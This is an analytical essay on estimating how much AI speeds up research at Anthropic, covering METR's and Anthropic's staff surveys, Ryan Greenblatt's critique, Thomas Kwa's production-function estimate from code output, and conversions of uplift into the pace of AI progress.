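METR asked one of the value questions about three dates. The median respondent recalled 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that programmers in METR's trial believed they were getting that spring, when AI was slowing them down. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so 1.3x could be right for them. But a year of hindsight doesn't seem to have lowered the typical estimate.

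METR used a convenience sample, recruited through GitHub, academic directories, X, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of those it emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their networks. METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200 each. Participants had programmed for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only seven months. People who finish a long survey about AI may have thought about it more than most, or hold unusual views on it, so the medians are a poor guide to technical workers in general.

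METR checked whether each person's answers were consistent. It gave each response points for anomalies, such as one value answer implying that AI helped and another implying that it hurt, and removed the 10 worst of the 359 responses. Only about a third of respondents had no anomalies. By far the most common anomaly was a breakdown of working time that added up to at least 150%. Answers to the value questions correlated moderately with one another. The median for speed is less robust than the other medians because it can change with how strictly responses are filtered.

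These checks can show that people hold a fairly stable belief about AI's effect, but not that the belief is true. To check whether it is true, METR looked at the seven people who had claimed at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could see public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. Two others described results that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents can do. A fifth did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two had given too little detail to judge. This is the only part of the survey that compares people's answers with their work, but it covers only seven people, and METR admits that this kind of review leaves a lot of room for its own bias.

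METR's own staff gave lower value estimates than any other group. They know about the perception gap from the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected their estimates toward the truth, or overcorrected. They may also do different work from the other respondents, or have less freedom to shift their time toward tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation, which is also the most flattering to METR, but the survey can't show which is right. If staff did adjust their estimates because of the trial, then knowing about one study is enough to change people's answers noticeably, so the answers can't rest very firmly on what people observe at work.

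### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and published the questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*. The main question was "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?", with answers ranging from "I get less done than before" to "I get >100% more done in the same time". On average, staff reported a gain of 50% and recalled a gain of 20% for a year earlier. The top answer covered every gain above 100%, so someone who felt ten times as productive had to give the same answer as someone who felt slightly more than twice as productive. About 14% chose it. The form began by asking for the person's name, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may have led staff to exaggerate Claude's benefits.

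Most of Anthropic's later figures come from system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model's abilities and risks. The table shows all these figures converted to multipliers.

| When | Who answered | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Claude in their current work | 1.5x on average |
| November 2025 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users of Claude Code | Opus 4.5 | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
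| February 2026 | 16 staff from a wider range of roles | Opus 4.6 | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| April 2026 | 130 research staff | Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | About 4x |
| October 2026 | Staff who voted with emoji on Slack | The most capable internal model | About 12x on average |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 people, recruited mainly from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, after they had spent over two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. Half reported that their productivity had at least doubled, and a few very large answers pulled the mean well above the median. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included people in maintenance and general research roles. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700% more productivity. The mean fell, which Anthropic attributes to the change in who answered, so comparing only the headline numbers could suggest that the newer model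 helped less.

The best-known estimate is a fourfold gain, from a survey in which Anthropic asked technical staff how much Mythos Preview raised their productivity "relative to zero AI assistance". Anthropic reports that answers varied widely, with a geometric mean (an average that gives less weight to extreme values) "on the order of 4×". Its later essay *When AI builds itself* gives about 4x as the median. Anthropic writes that it takes the result seriously and that it fits the company's own experience of the model. In a separate survey, only one of 18 staff thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. The two surveys give very different impressions of the model, but they are compatible because a tool can save people a lot of time without being able to do a whole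 job.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had not published the question it asked or how long people took to answer it. Anthropic added some detail in the system card for its next model, Opus 4.7. Without a precise definition, 4x could mean a researcher uplift or only that people's current tasks would take four times as long without AI. Greenblatt thinks a researcher uplift of 4x is very unlikely, and says he would expect powerful AI much sooner if he came to believe it. His low-confidence guess for Mythos Preview is about 1.55x, and he believes the estimates of Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question are closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

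METR likewise guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI. If so, Anthropic's 4x should be compared with the 3x that METR's respondents gave for speed, and the two surveys' results are much closer than they seem.

The 12x figure deserves the least weight. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic used informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Colleagues can see one another's emoji votes, and a few enthusiasts can raise an average a lot. Better models probably account for some of the rise since April, but the method also changed, so the two polls don't show that the speedup tripled in six months.

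### A survey that may have understated the model

Staff surveys can also err in the other direction. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The model had passed most of the tests that Anthropic used to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff. The important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months.

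The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that someone who saw a 49% chance and someone who saw no chance would both have chosen it. The sixteen responses with that answer therefore could not establish that the risk was very low.

METR also objected to the survey's framing. The form's opening line described the survey as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in" a level of Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so staff could easily tell which answer the company expected.

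Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, though it told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR called this a significant issue in its original review. An accurate report would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up conversation, and that one didn't answer directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and dropped the objection from an updated version of its review.

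METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed people hard. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because nobody had reported Opus 4.6 automating a field of research in the months since its release. For future surveys, it recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option such as "below 1% chance".

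### Why honest answers can mislead

These estimates can be too high even if nobody exaggerates. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and estimated that 27% of that work would not have happened without it. That is about a sixth of everything they did (0.59 × 0.27 = 0.16). Their examples included dashboards, small tools, extra tests and documentation, and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. If they count the hours this work would have taken without AI as time saved, they overstate their speedup, because nobody would have spent those hours.

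METR gives an example in which a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't help with the rest of her work. The whole week's output would have taken 3.9 times as long without AI (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), so she could truthfully say that AI makes her almost four times faster. But if the website is worth twice as much as what she would otherwise have done in those four hours, AI makes her week's work only 1.1 times as valuable (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2).

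METR expected many such cases and was surprised that people's answers about speed and value didn't differ more. Perhaps people spend less time than METR thought on extra tasks that take little effort. But METR suspects that people commonly think in terms of speed, and some may have done so even when asked about value. If so, the value medians of 1.4x to 2x are also somewhat too high.

It is hard to imagine last month without AI, partly because people would have spent it differently. They would have chosen other tasks, asked colleagues for help and given up on some problems sooner, and they have to estimate what that would have produced. Remembering the bug that an agent fixed in ten minutes is much easier. Running several agents at once makes estimating harder, since Becker and colleagues found that it made even recorded times unreliable.

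Another common explanation is that waiting for an AI feels like resting, so people may not count it as working time. Tedious work may also feel longer than it is. Anthropic's staff said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves, so handing it over could make the day feel more productive even if it saved no time. Both explanations are plausible, but none of these surveys tested them. In METR's first trial, waiting for output took up only about 4% of the time, so waiting can't explain most of the gap between the programmers' estimates and METR's measurements.

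### Can the 2025 gap correct a 2026 answer?

Programmers in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their task time by 39 percentage points, but there is more than one way to apply that error to a newer report of a 4x speedup.

A fixed discount adds 39 percentage points to the time people say they take with AI, measured as a share of the time they would take without it. A reported 4x speedup means taking 25% of the time, which the discount corrects to 64%, or a 1.56x speedup. A proportional discount divides the reported speedup by about 1.5, the factor by which people overestimated their speedup in the trial, so 4x becomes 2.7x.

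| Reported speedup | Fixed discount of 39 points | Proportional discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x (the 2025 trial) | 0.84x | 0.84x |
| 2x | 1.12x | 1.3x |
| 4x | 1.56x | 2.7x |
| 12x | 2.1x | 8.1x |

The two rules agree in the first row because both are derived from it, and the trial has no second data point that could show which is better. The fixed discount can't be right for large gains, because even if AI reduced the time to nothing, the rule would give a speedup of only 2.56x. Subtracting the difference between the multipliers, 0.41, would barely correct the 4x estimate, reducing it to 3.6x. The proportional rule gives more sensible results, but it depends on a trial of 16 people. The uncertainty in the measured slowdown alone means that it could turn 4x into anything from 2.3x to 3.1x.

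The error probably also varies across people and years. A programmer can mistake a 19% slowdown for a speedup because the time individual tasks take varies by far more than that, but it would be harder to mistake no speedup for a fourfold one. People have also had more practice with AI since METR's trial, and some have heard about it. Anthropic argues that its staff tend not to delegate the kind of work that slowed METR's programmers down, such as tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge of a large codebase, but its evidence is the staff's own reports. Some respondents reported spending more time on tasks with Claude, mostly on fixing and understanding its code, so people do notice some slowdowns.

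On the other hand, the discount based on the 2025 trial may be too small. The programmers in that trial had listed their tasks in advance, so they couldn't inflate their estimates by counting work that was worth doing only with AI. People who answer surveys in 2026 can make that mistake as well as the one the programmers made.

METR knows of only one study, the 2025 trial, that compared people's estimates with measurements of the same quantity for the same people. Surveys generally report larger gains than experiments, but most of the experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys are more recent. The difference therefore reflects both errors in people's estimates and real improvement in the models, and METR finds it difficult to say how much is error.

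A rough calculation shows how much an honest estimate of 4x could shrink. In METR's survey, the value medians were about 0.47 to 0.67 times the speed median. If the same holds at Anthropic, 4x in speed is 1.9x to 2.7x in value. Applying the proportional discount from the trial reduces that to about 1.3x to 1.8x, a range that includes Greenblatt's 1.55x. Both ratios are shaky, so the answer could easily lie outside this range. The calculation makes it hard to read the poll as evidence that Anthropic's researchers get four times as much useful work done, but it doesn't support the view that AI does nothing for them.

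### Better ways to ask

METR has two main recommendations for companies that want to track how much AI speeds up their research. The first is to define the question carefully and ask about value instead of speed. The second is to ask managers or people who study productivity, not only the people doing the work. Managers decide how much to spend on AI tools and don't have to guess at their own performance, though they could still be impressed by a lot of output that isn't worth much.

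METR would also shorten its survey, since many participants complained of fatigue. It wants to run a similar survey inside the major AI companies, so that their answers can be compared, and to survey the same people again over time. It could then check whether the 2.5x they predicted for 2027 matches what they report that year, though both numbers would still be self-reports.

Greenblatt cares less about a representative sample. In a proposal published by Redwood Research, he suggests surveying employees who demonstrably understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in forecasting AI. He would also like companies to publish the views of named leaders, such as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, with their reasons and a precise definition of uplift. Ideally, an outside organization would conduct the surveys and interviews the same way at every company. His approach deals with the confusion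 over definitions better than a Slack poll can. But employees who like to forecast AI probably have firm opinions about how fast it is advancing, and those opinions could influence their estimates as much as what they see at work.

METR has the most demanding idea. It had asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and employers get most of the benefit from their employees' work. It suggests asking employers the same question, and making the employees' version real by taking away some people's AI for a month. A company that did this could compare what those people had predicted with what they got done, if enough of them agreed to take part.

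## What does eight times as much code say about a researcher's output?

By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were merging about eight times as much code per person as before coding agents. That figure comes from records, so it doesn't rely on anyone's memory or require them to imagine a month without AI. In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa used it to estimate researcher uplift, the speedup in all of a researcher's work that would be as useful as having AI. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably raised uplift above 2x at Anthropic, with a central estimate of about 2.5x. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no person besides Kwa did.

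### From code to research

In economics, a production function is a formula that calculates the value of output from the quantity of each input. Kwa's production function has two inputs, the code a researcher produces and everything else they produce, such as ideas, experiments, written documents and advice to colleagues.

The most common production function is called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = code^b × other work^(1 − b)

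The exponent b measures how much research output depends on code. Under this function, people who maximize their output spend a fraction b of their time coding, however fast coding becomes. AI lets them write more code in each hour, but each additional line adds less to their output, and the two effects cancel. So b is also the share of time that people spent coding before AI. Kwa sets b at 0.5, roughly the median of the values considered reasonable by the people Kwa asked.

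If researchers still spend half their time coding and produce eight times as much code, each hour of coding must produce eight times as much. Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help with their other work, so the multiplier for that half is 1. Researcher uplift is then 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or 2.83x. The same rule gave a value uplift of 2.24x for the hypothetical engineer whose pull requests became five times faster.

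The uplift depends heavily on b, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. It is 2.30x if b is 0.4, 1.87x if b is 0.3, and exactly 2x if b is one third. Kwa admits to substantial uncertainty about b and says a more thorough analysis should vary it, but keeps it at 0.5 throughout.

### When coding is a bottleneck

Cobb-Douglas also fixes how easily code can replace other work, by setting the elasticity of substitution, σ, to exactly 1. Below 1, the two inputs are complements, like left and right shoes, and above 1 they are substitutes, like butter and margarine. Nobody knows which describes AI research better, so Kwa tries a range of values in a more general function, known as CES for "constant elasticity of substitution". If s is the coding uplift, U the researcher uplift and M the factor by which code output has risen, then

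U = [b × s^(σ − 1) + 1 − b]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = s^σ × U^(1 − σ)

Anthropic has published M, which is 8, but not s. For a given b and σ, the two equations together determine s and U.

Suppose b and σ are both 0.5, which makes coding and other work fairly strong complements. The second equation becomes √(s × U) = 8, so s × U = 64. The first becomes U = 4/(1 + 1/√s)². Solving them gives √s = 2 + √8, or about 4.83, so s is about 23.3. Coding is therefore about 23 times faster per hour, and U is 64/23.3, or about 2.75x.

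In this case researchers have cut their coding from 50% of their time to 17%, because code no longer limits their research. They still produce eight times as much code as before (23.3 × 0.17/0.50 ≈ 8). They also spend 83% of their time on other work instead of 50%, so they do 1.66 times as much of it. Research output rises much less than the amount of code because this other work limits it.

Kwa's results for other values of σ are surprisingly similar:

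| Elasticity σ | Coding uplift needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

METR's interactive chart *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains this by two opposing effects. If the inputs are complements, researchers move time away from coding, so coding must have become more than eight times faster to produce eight times as much code, but the extra code is worth less. If the inputs are substitutes, the extra code is worth more, but some of it comes from more time spent coding and not from AI's speed.

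The two effects cancel almost exactly only because code output rose by a factor close to e², or about 7.39. If code output had risen 2.5x instead, the same equations would give from 1.45x to 1.72x as σ goes from 2 to 0.5. That range is still fairly narrow, but proportionally wider than the one for an eightfold rise.

The eightfold rise also suggests that σ is above 0. If σ were 0, every useful line of code would need a matching amount of other work. Researchers who already spent half their time on that work could at most double it, so they would have no reason to more than double their code. Kwa argues that σ is at least 0.5, because a smaller value would require coding to be more than 23 times faster and take up less than 17% of people's time.

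A little evidence supports the limit on speed. METR had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. People use an agent where it helps most, so the average savings over all their coding were probably lower. But Anthropic's staff had better models by the second quarter.

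### Low-stakes code

AI probably speeds up writing a throwaway plotting script more than writing the code that runs an expensive training job. Kwa therefore also splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts, treats them as complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and assumes that the high-stakes speedup is the cube root of the low-stakes one.

Suppose researchers split their coding time evenly between low-stakes and high-stakes code before AI. For total code to rise eightfold, AI has to speed up low-stakes code by 22.6x and high-stakes code by 2.8x. Researchers then shift time toward high-stakes code and end up with 11.8 times as much low-stakes code and 4.2 times as much high-stakes code, which averages to 8. Because the scarcer kind limits the value of the other, the code is worth only about 6.2 times as much as before. Researcher uplift is the square root of that, or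 about 2.5x.

Kwa varies the low-stakes share of coding time from 30% to 90% and gets uplifts from 2.33x to 2.66x. However, one of the formulas behind these figures treats that share as a fraction of coding time, while another treats it as a weight on the value of code. The two are equivalent only when the split is even. Treating the share as a fraction of time throughout gives about 2.4x to 2.8x, which is still consistent with the claim of more than 2x.

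### Is the new code worth as much as the old?

All these versions assume that a line merged in 2026 does as much as a line merged in 2024. AI could break this assumption by using more lines to do the same work. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten programmers completed some tasks with AI and others without it, and Kwa compared the number of lines they added. The pull requests for the AI tasks were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long. Random assignment should have made the tasks similar, but some of the extra code may have done extra work.

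Kwa's central estimate of wordiness, which the post calls "sketchy", is 1.83x. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real code, and the square root of that is 2.1x. The version with low-stakes code gives 1.84x to 2.08x. So wordiness alone, at a level METR's data support, is enough to bring the estimate down to about 2x.

The timing of the increase suggests that padding doesn't explain all of it. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code when output was at 2.5x, and Kwa's impression is that newer models are not much wordier. Even if the entire rise to 2.5x was padding, output then grew another 3.2x, which would give an uplift of 1.8x. But Kwa concedes that researchers who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, and unread code can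 become more bloated.

AI can also write concise code that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistical methods for one sanity check. METR's staff call such luxuries Cadillac tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that the time such tasks would have taken by hand can overstate their value by any factor. One of the two started building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one from a single request. Months of work now took minutes, but he hadn't thought the apps worth building even when earlier AI tools had reduced the effort, so they can't have been worth much.

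This work has a guaranteed minimum value only if people choose their tasks sensibly. In that case, someone who spends an hour with AI on a task that would take 25 hours by hand must think it at least as useful as an hour of ordinary coding. Each of those 25 hours is then worth at least 4% of an ordinary hour, which is a very low minimum.

Subtracting all the low-value code from the eightfold figure would be a mistake, because the production function already includes diminishing returns. In the Cobb-Douglas version, an extra line at today's volume adds only about 35% as much as an extra line did before AI. A further discount is justified only if the new code is worth less than that. If three of every eight lines are as good as the old code and the other five are worth a tenth as much, useful code has risen 3.5x and the uplift is 1.9x.

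Treating "coding" as a single activity may hide much of this. METR makes the same point about Tamkin and McCrory's calculation of how much Claude raises productivity across the economy. They estimated that Claude makes certain tasks five times faster and that such tasks make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, which implies a gain of about 17%. METR objects that each type of task contains many different jobs, and that people bring Claude the ones it does best. Claude could speed up those jobs fivefold while barely speeding up the rest.

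### Whose code is it?

Anthropic counts a person as an active contributor if they have written any code in the past twelve months. If salespeople have recently started merging small changes, they pull the average down, and the gain for researchers is more than eightfold. If occasional contributors have left the count, the average has gone up without anyone working faster. For example, if a fifth of the old contributors wrote almost nothing and have since left it, the like-for-like increase is 6.4x and the uplift is 2.5x. Kwa considers a large change of this kind unlikely.

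A more serious problem is that Anthropic also sells software, and nothing it has published separates research from its other work. Code for Claude Code or another product may win customers without advancing AI research. Kwa accepts that research would have sped up less than the estimate if the gains were concentrated in non-research jobs.

The table shows the result of the Cobb-Douglas formula under each of these corrections. The last column shows how much lower the result is if researchers spent only a third of their time coding before AI.

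| Assumption about the code | Increase in useful code | Uplift if half of time was coding | Uplift if a third was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8x | 2.83x | 2.00x |
| AI code is 1.22x as long | 6.6x | 2.56x | 1.87x |
| A fifth of contributors left the count | 6.4x | 2.53x | 1.86x |
| AI code is 1.83x as long | 4.4x | 2.09x | 1.64x |
| Five lines in eight are worth a tenth | 3.5x | 1.87x | 1.52x |
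| AI code is 2.57x as long | 3.1x | 1.76x | 1.46x |

### Do researchers divide their time well?

Kwa infers what code is worth from how much of it people choose to write. The inference is valid only if people divide their time in the way that most helps research. Kwa calls this assumption "somewhat dubious", since people may also write code because it is fun, convenient or company policy.

Kwa reasons that extra code must be a reasonable substitute for other work, because researchers wouldn't waste their time. One reader of Kwa's post argued that you could just as well start from the premise that code is a poor substitute and conclude that researchers must be wasting some of their time.

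Suppose Anthropic's researchers now spend 70% of their time coding, up from 50%. If they produce eight times as much code, they would be writing 5.7 times as much per hour of coding, but doing only 60% as much other work as before.

- If this is the best way to divide their time, σ is about 1.5 and their uplift is 2.86x.
- If σ is 1 and they code this much because they enjoy it, their uplift is √(8 × 0.6), or 2.19x.
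- If σ is 0.5, the lost work hurts much more, and their uplift is only 1.12x.

The code count is the same in all three cases. So σ matters a great deal to the result unless people allocate their time well.

METR's 2025 trial gives a reason for doubt, because the programmers in it kept using AI while it slowed them down. Kwa attributes this partly to inexperience with the tools, a problem Anthropic's staff don't have. But METR points out that people can only act on the speedup they perceive. They may also spend time on AI now because they expect to benefit later. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines of code, but one reader suspected that people have an incentive to raise a number that is so visible and widely reported.

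Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub developers provides a rough check on Kwa's formula. Developers who adopted supervised agents changed 8.4 times as many lines of code, almost the same increase as at Anthropic. With b at 0.5, the formula would give them an uplift of 2.9x, but their pull requests rose by only 65% and their releases by only 20%. Neither count measures value, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on applying the formula to lines of code outside Anthropic. This is weaker evidence about Anthropic's own researchers, who write much of their code to run experiments and never release it to customers.

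Demirer and colleagues also estimate an elasticity of 0.25, well below Kwa's minimum of 0.5, but the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. Theirs applies to each step between writing lines and releasing software, and their calculation holds human effort at the later steps fixed. In Kwa's model, people can move their time to wherever it is most useful. If the elasticity were 0.25 in that model, producing eight times as much code would require coding to be about 270 times faster and take up only 1.5% of researchers' time, and the uplift would still be about 2.5x. To defeat the argument, a sceptic therefore has to argue both that the other work is a bottleneck and that much of the new code wasn't worth writing.

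### How large a discount is reasonable?

Nate Rush, a coauthor of METR's 2025 trial, takes roughly this position in a comment that Kwa quotes. He agrees that an uplift of 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the increase in real code is closer to 2.5x, "and then the argument falls apart". Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, a 2.5x increase in code would be an uplift of 1.6x. Rush is also more concerned than Kwa about whose code Anthropic counts.

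Kwa replies in effect that the uplift could also be higher, because the model leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code. If AI makes that other work 1.3x faster, 2.83x becomes 3.2x, and Rush's 1.6x becomes 1.8x. Code output was also still growing, and Kwa extrapolates it to over 10x by the end of the quarter.

Kwa thinks an uplift below 2x would need very large effects from wordiness, low-value code or badly spent time, but this seems too strong. Even if coding takes up half of researchers' time, the formula gives only 2x once half of the increase in code is discounted. That discount would be justified if AI code were 1.4 times as long and 30% of it were worthless. The code count makes it hard to believe that researchers at Anthropic gain nothing from AI, but it fits an uplift of 1.6x about as well as one of 2.5x.

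### Why a code share says even less

Kwa's calculation at least starts from how much code people produce, which the share of code written by AI doesn't measure. A programmer who used to write 100 lines a day by hand might now write 20 while AI writes 80. The AI share is then 80%, but she produces no more code than before. If she still writes 100 lines and AI adds 400, the share is also 80%, but she produces five times as much. The share can even rise to 80% if she works more slowly. One commenter on Redwood Research's blog considers the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure because AI also changes what work a company does.

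Anthropic's two figures are hard to reconcile without more detail. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the code and the total rose eightfold, the other 20% would be 1.6 times all the code people used to merge. People probably don't type more code than before, and one employee Anthropic quotes hadn't written any in about five months. Either the company's tracking misses so many of Claude's lines that the true share is well above 80%, or the eightfold total includes a lot of code generated by other software. In the second case, the eightfold figure overstates even how much coding has grown.

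### What data would narrow the range

Records of how researchers divided their time before and after AI would help most. The earlier records would give b, which affects the answer as much as any of the corrections to the code. The change since then would give σ, provided people spend their time well. If coding still takes about half their time, σ is close to 1. Calendars and activity logs would be better than questionnaires because they don't rely on memory.

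Wordiness is easy to measure. One experiment suggested in the discussion under Kwa's post would give a model large samples of human and AI code and have it delete as many lines as it can without changing what the code does. Comparing how much of each remains would give a figure for Anthropic's own code, to use in place of the wide range from METR's trial. Other models could then rate how useful the remaining code is, ideally with research code kept separate from product code. Anthropic could also publish the increase for its median researcher alongside the average for all contributors.

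Some relevant data may already exist but be hidden from outsiders. A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain its redactions from METR's autumn 2026 assessment. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White declined to give the committee the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Publishing it might not settle the question, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

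## How much faster does AI progress go when researchers work faster?

Researchers who work four times faster still have the same chips for their experiments. Anthropic makes this point in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which also reported the 4x staff poll. Anthropic calls computing power, or "compute", "a key ingredient" of progress, because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%.

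When researchers work faster, the chips for larger training runs don't arrive any sooner. Making researchers 4x as fast should therefore speed up AI progress by less than 4x, but estimates of how much less vary widely.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked out what a 4x uplift would mean. He starts from a simple case. If researchers worked X times faster and also had X times as much compute for experiments, research would go about X times faster. The exponents in his formula, which he guesses are 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, therefore add up to one. With a 4x uplift and no extra compute:

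- research speedup = 4^0.55 × 1^0.45 = 2.14x
- pace of AI progress = 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 = 1.76x

Greenblatt rounds these to 2.15x and 1.75x. The second line uses his estimate that two-thirds of progress comes from better methods and one-third from larger training runs. To double the pace of AI progress, research would have to go 2.5x faster (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2), which takes an uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3x.

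The compute term compares a company with the same company without AI, so chips it would have bought anyway don't count as a gain. AI can reduce this term, because coding agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If agents took a tenth of the chips used for experiments, the research speedup would be about 5% lower under Greenblatt's formula (0.9^0.45 = 0.95).

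Greenblatt doesn't believe the uplift was 4x, partly because Anthropic hadn't said what its poll measured. He guesses it was 1.55x, which would make AI progress about 1.18 times as fast. For research engineering alone, he guesses 1.75x.

If the 4x figure were true, the resulting 1.75x pace of progress would be close to Anthropic's 2x threshold, a much more dramatic finding than the company's presentation suggested. Greenblatt's median forecast for the full automation of coding would have dropped from four years away to about 1.3 years. Most of that change would have come from learning that models were already more capable than he had thought, and only a little from the faster progress itself.

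### How much uplift would double the pace?

As Greenblatt understands it, doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 8x in the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts when AI will reach various abilities. His own calculation is a simplified version of that model with different constants. Anthropic's system card estimates that doubling the pace would take a much larger uplift, "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40x. It estimates that the observed uplift speeds up progress by less than 2x.

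The table applies these conversions to three estimates of uplift: Greenblatt's 1.55x, Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x based on Anthropic's code output, and the poll's 4x. The AI Futures Project and Anthropic may not use Greenblatt's formula, so their rows use the exponent that makes his formula match their requirement for doubling.

| Conversion | Exponent on labor | Pace at 1.55x uplift | Pace at 2.5x | Pace at 4x | Uplift that doubles the pace |
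|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, high exponent | 0.70 | 1.24x | 1.60x | 2.09x | 3.7x |
| Greenblatt, best guess | 0.55 | 1.18x | 1.44x | 1.76x | 5.3x |
| AI Futures Project | 0.44 | 1.14x | 1.33x | 1.56x | 8x |
| Greenblatt, low exponent | 0.30 | 1.09x | 1.21x | 1.34x | 21x |
| Anthropic | 0.25 | 1.08x | 1.17x | 1.27x | 40x |

If the uplift is 1.55x, the choice of conversion hardly matters, because every row gives a speedup of between 8% and 24%. At 4x it matters a great deal, and two people who both accept the poll can disagree about whether Anthropic has already doubled its pace or is still far from doing so. Someone who believes the uplift is 4x and uses Anthropic's conversion expects about the same pace as someone who believes it is 2x and uses Greenblatt's.

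Greenblatt is very skeptical of Anthropic's figure and thinks a 40x uplift would far more than double the pace. His formula implies that doubling it takes an uplift of 5.4x, although he trusts the formula only for increases below about 30x. He suggests that Anthropic may have meant 40x on its own survey, which has no clear relation to any precise kind of uplift. But this explains the gap only if staff overestimate by a larger factor as models improve. If 4x on the survey corresponds to a true uplift of 1.55x, and that ratio stays the same, 40x on the survey corresponds to 15.5x, still almost three times the 5.4x from Greenblatt's formula.

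Anthropic hasn't published the calculation. Greenblatt asked the company to write it up or let outsiders review it privately, because Anthropic appears to use the result to decide how concerned to be. METR later told Anthropic that the 4x answers may have been too high, in findings that Anthropic published in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. METR didn't assess how Anthropic converts uplift into progress, because it considered that outside the scope of the work.

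### How much of progress comes from research?

Greenblatt's split of two thirds and one third is also a guess, but it can be checked against other published estimates. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4x to 5x a year since 2010. Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. Estimates of that reduction range from 3x a year for the first stage of training alone to 10x a year for the whole process. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of progress are proportional to their logarithms. If training compute grows 4.5x a year, methods account for 42% of progress at the low estimate (ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 4.5)) and 60% at the high one.

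Both shares are below Greenblatt's two thirds. With these shares and his exponents, a 4x uplift would speed up progress by 1.48x to 1.69x, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 5.9x to 9.1x. A different view of where progress comes from would therefore be enough to explain the difference between Greenblatt's 5.3x and the AI Futures Project's 8x, but not Anthropic's 40x. The range is uncertain, partly because companies have released little information about training compute since 2024.

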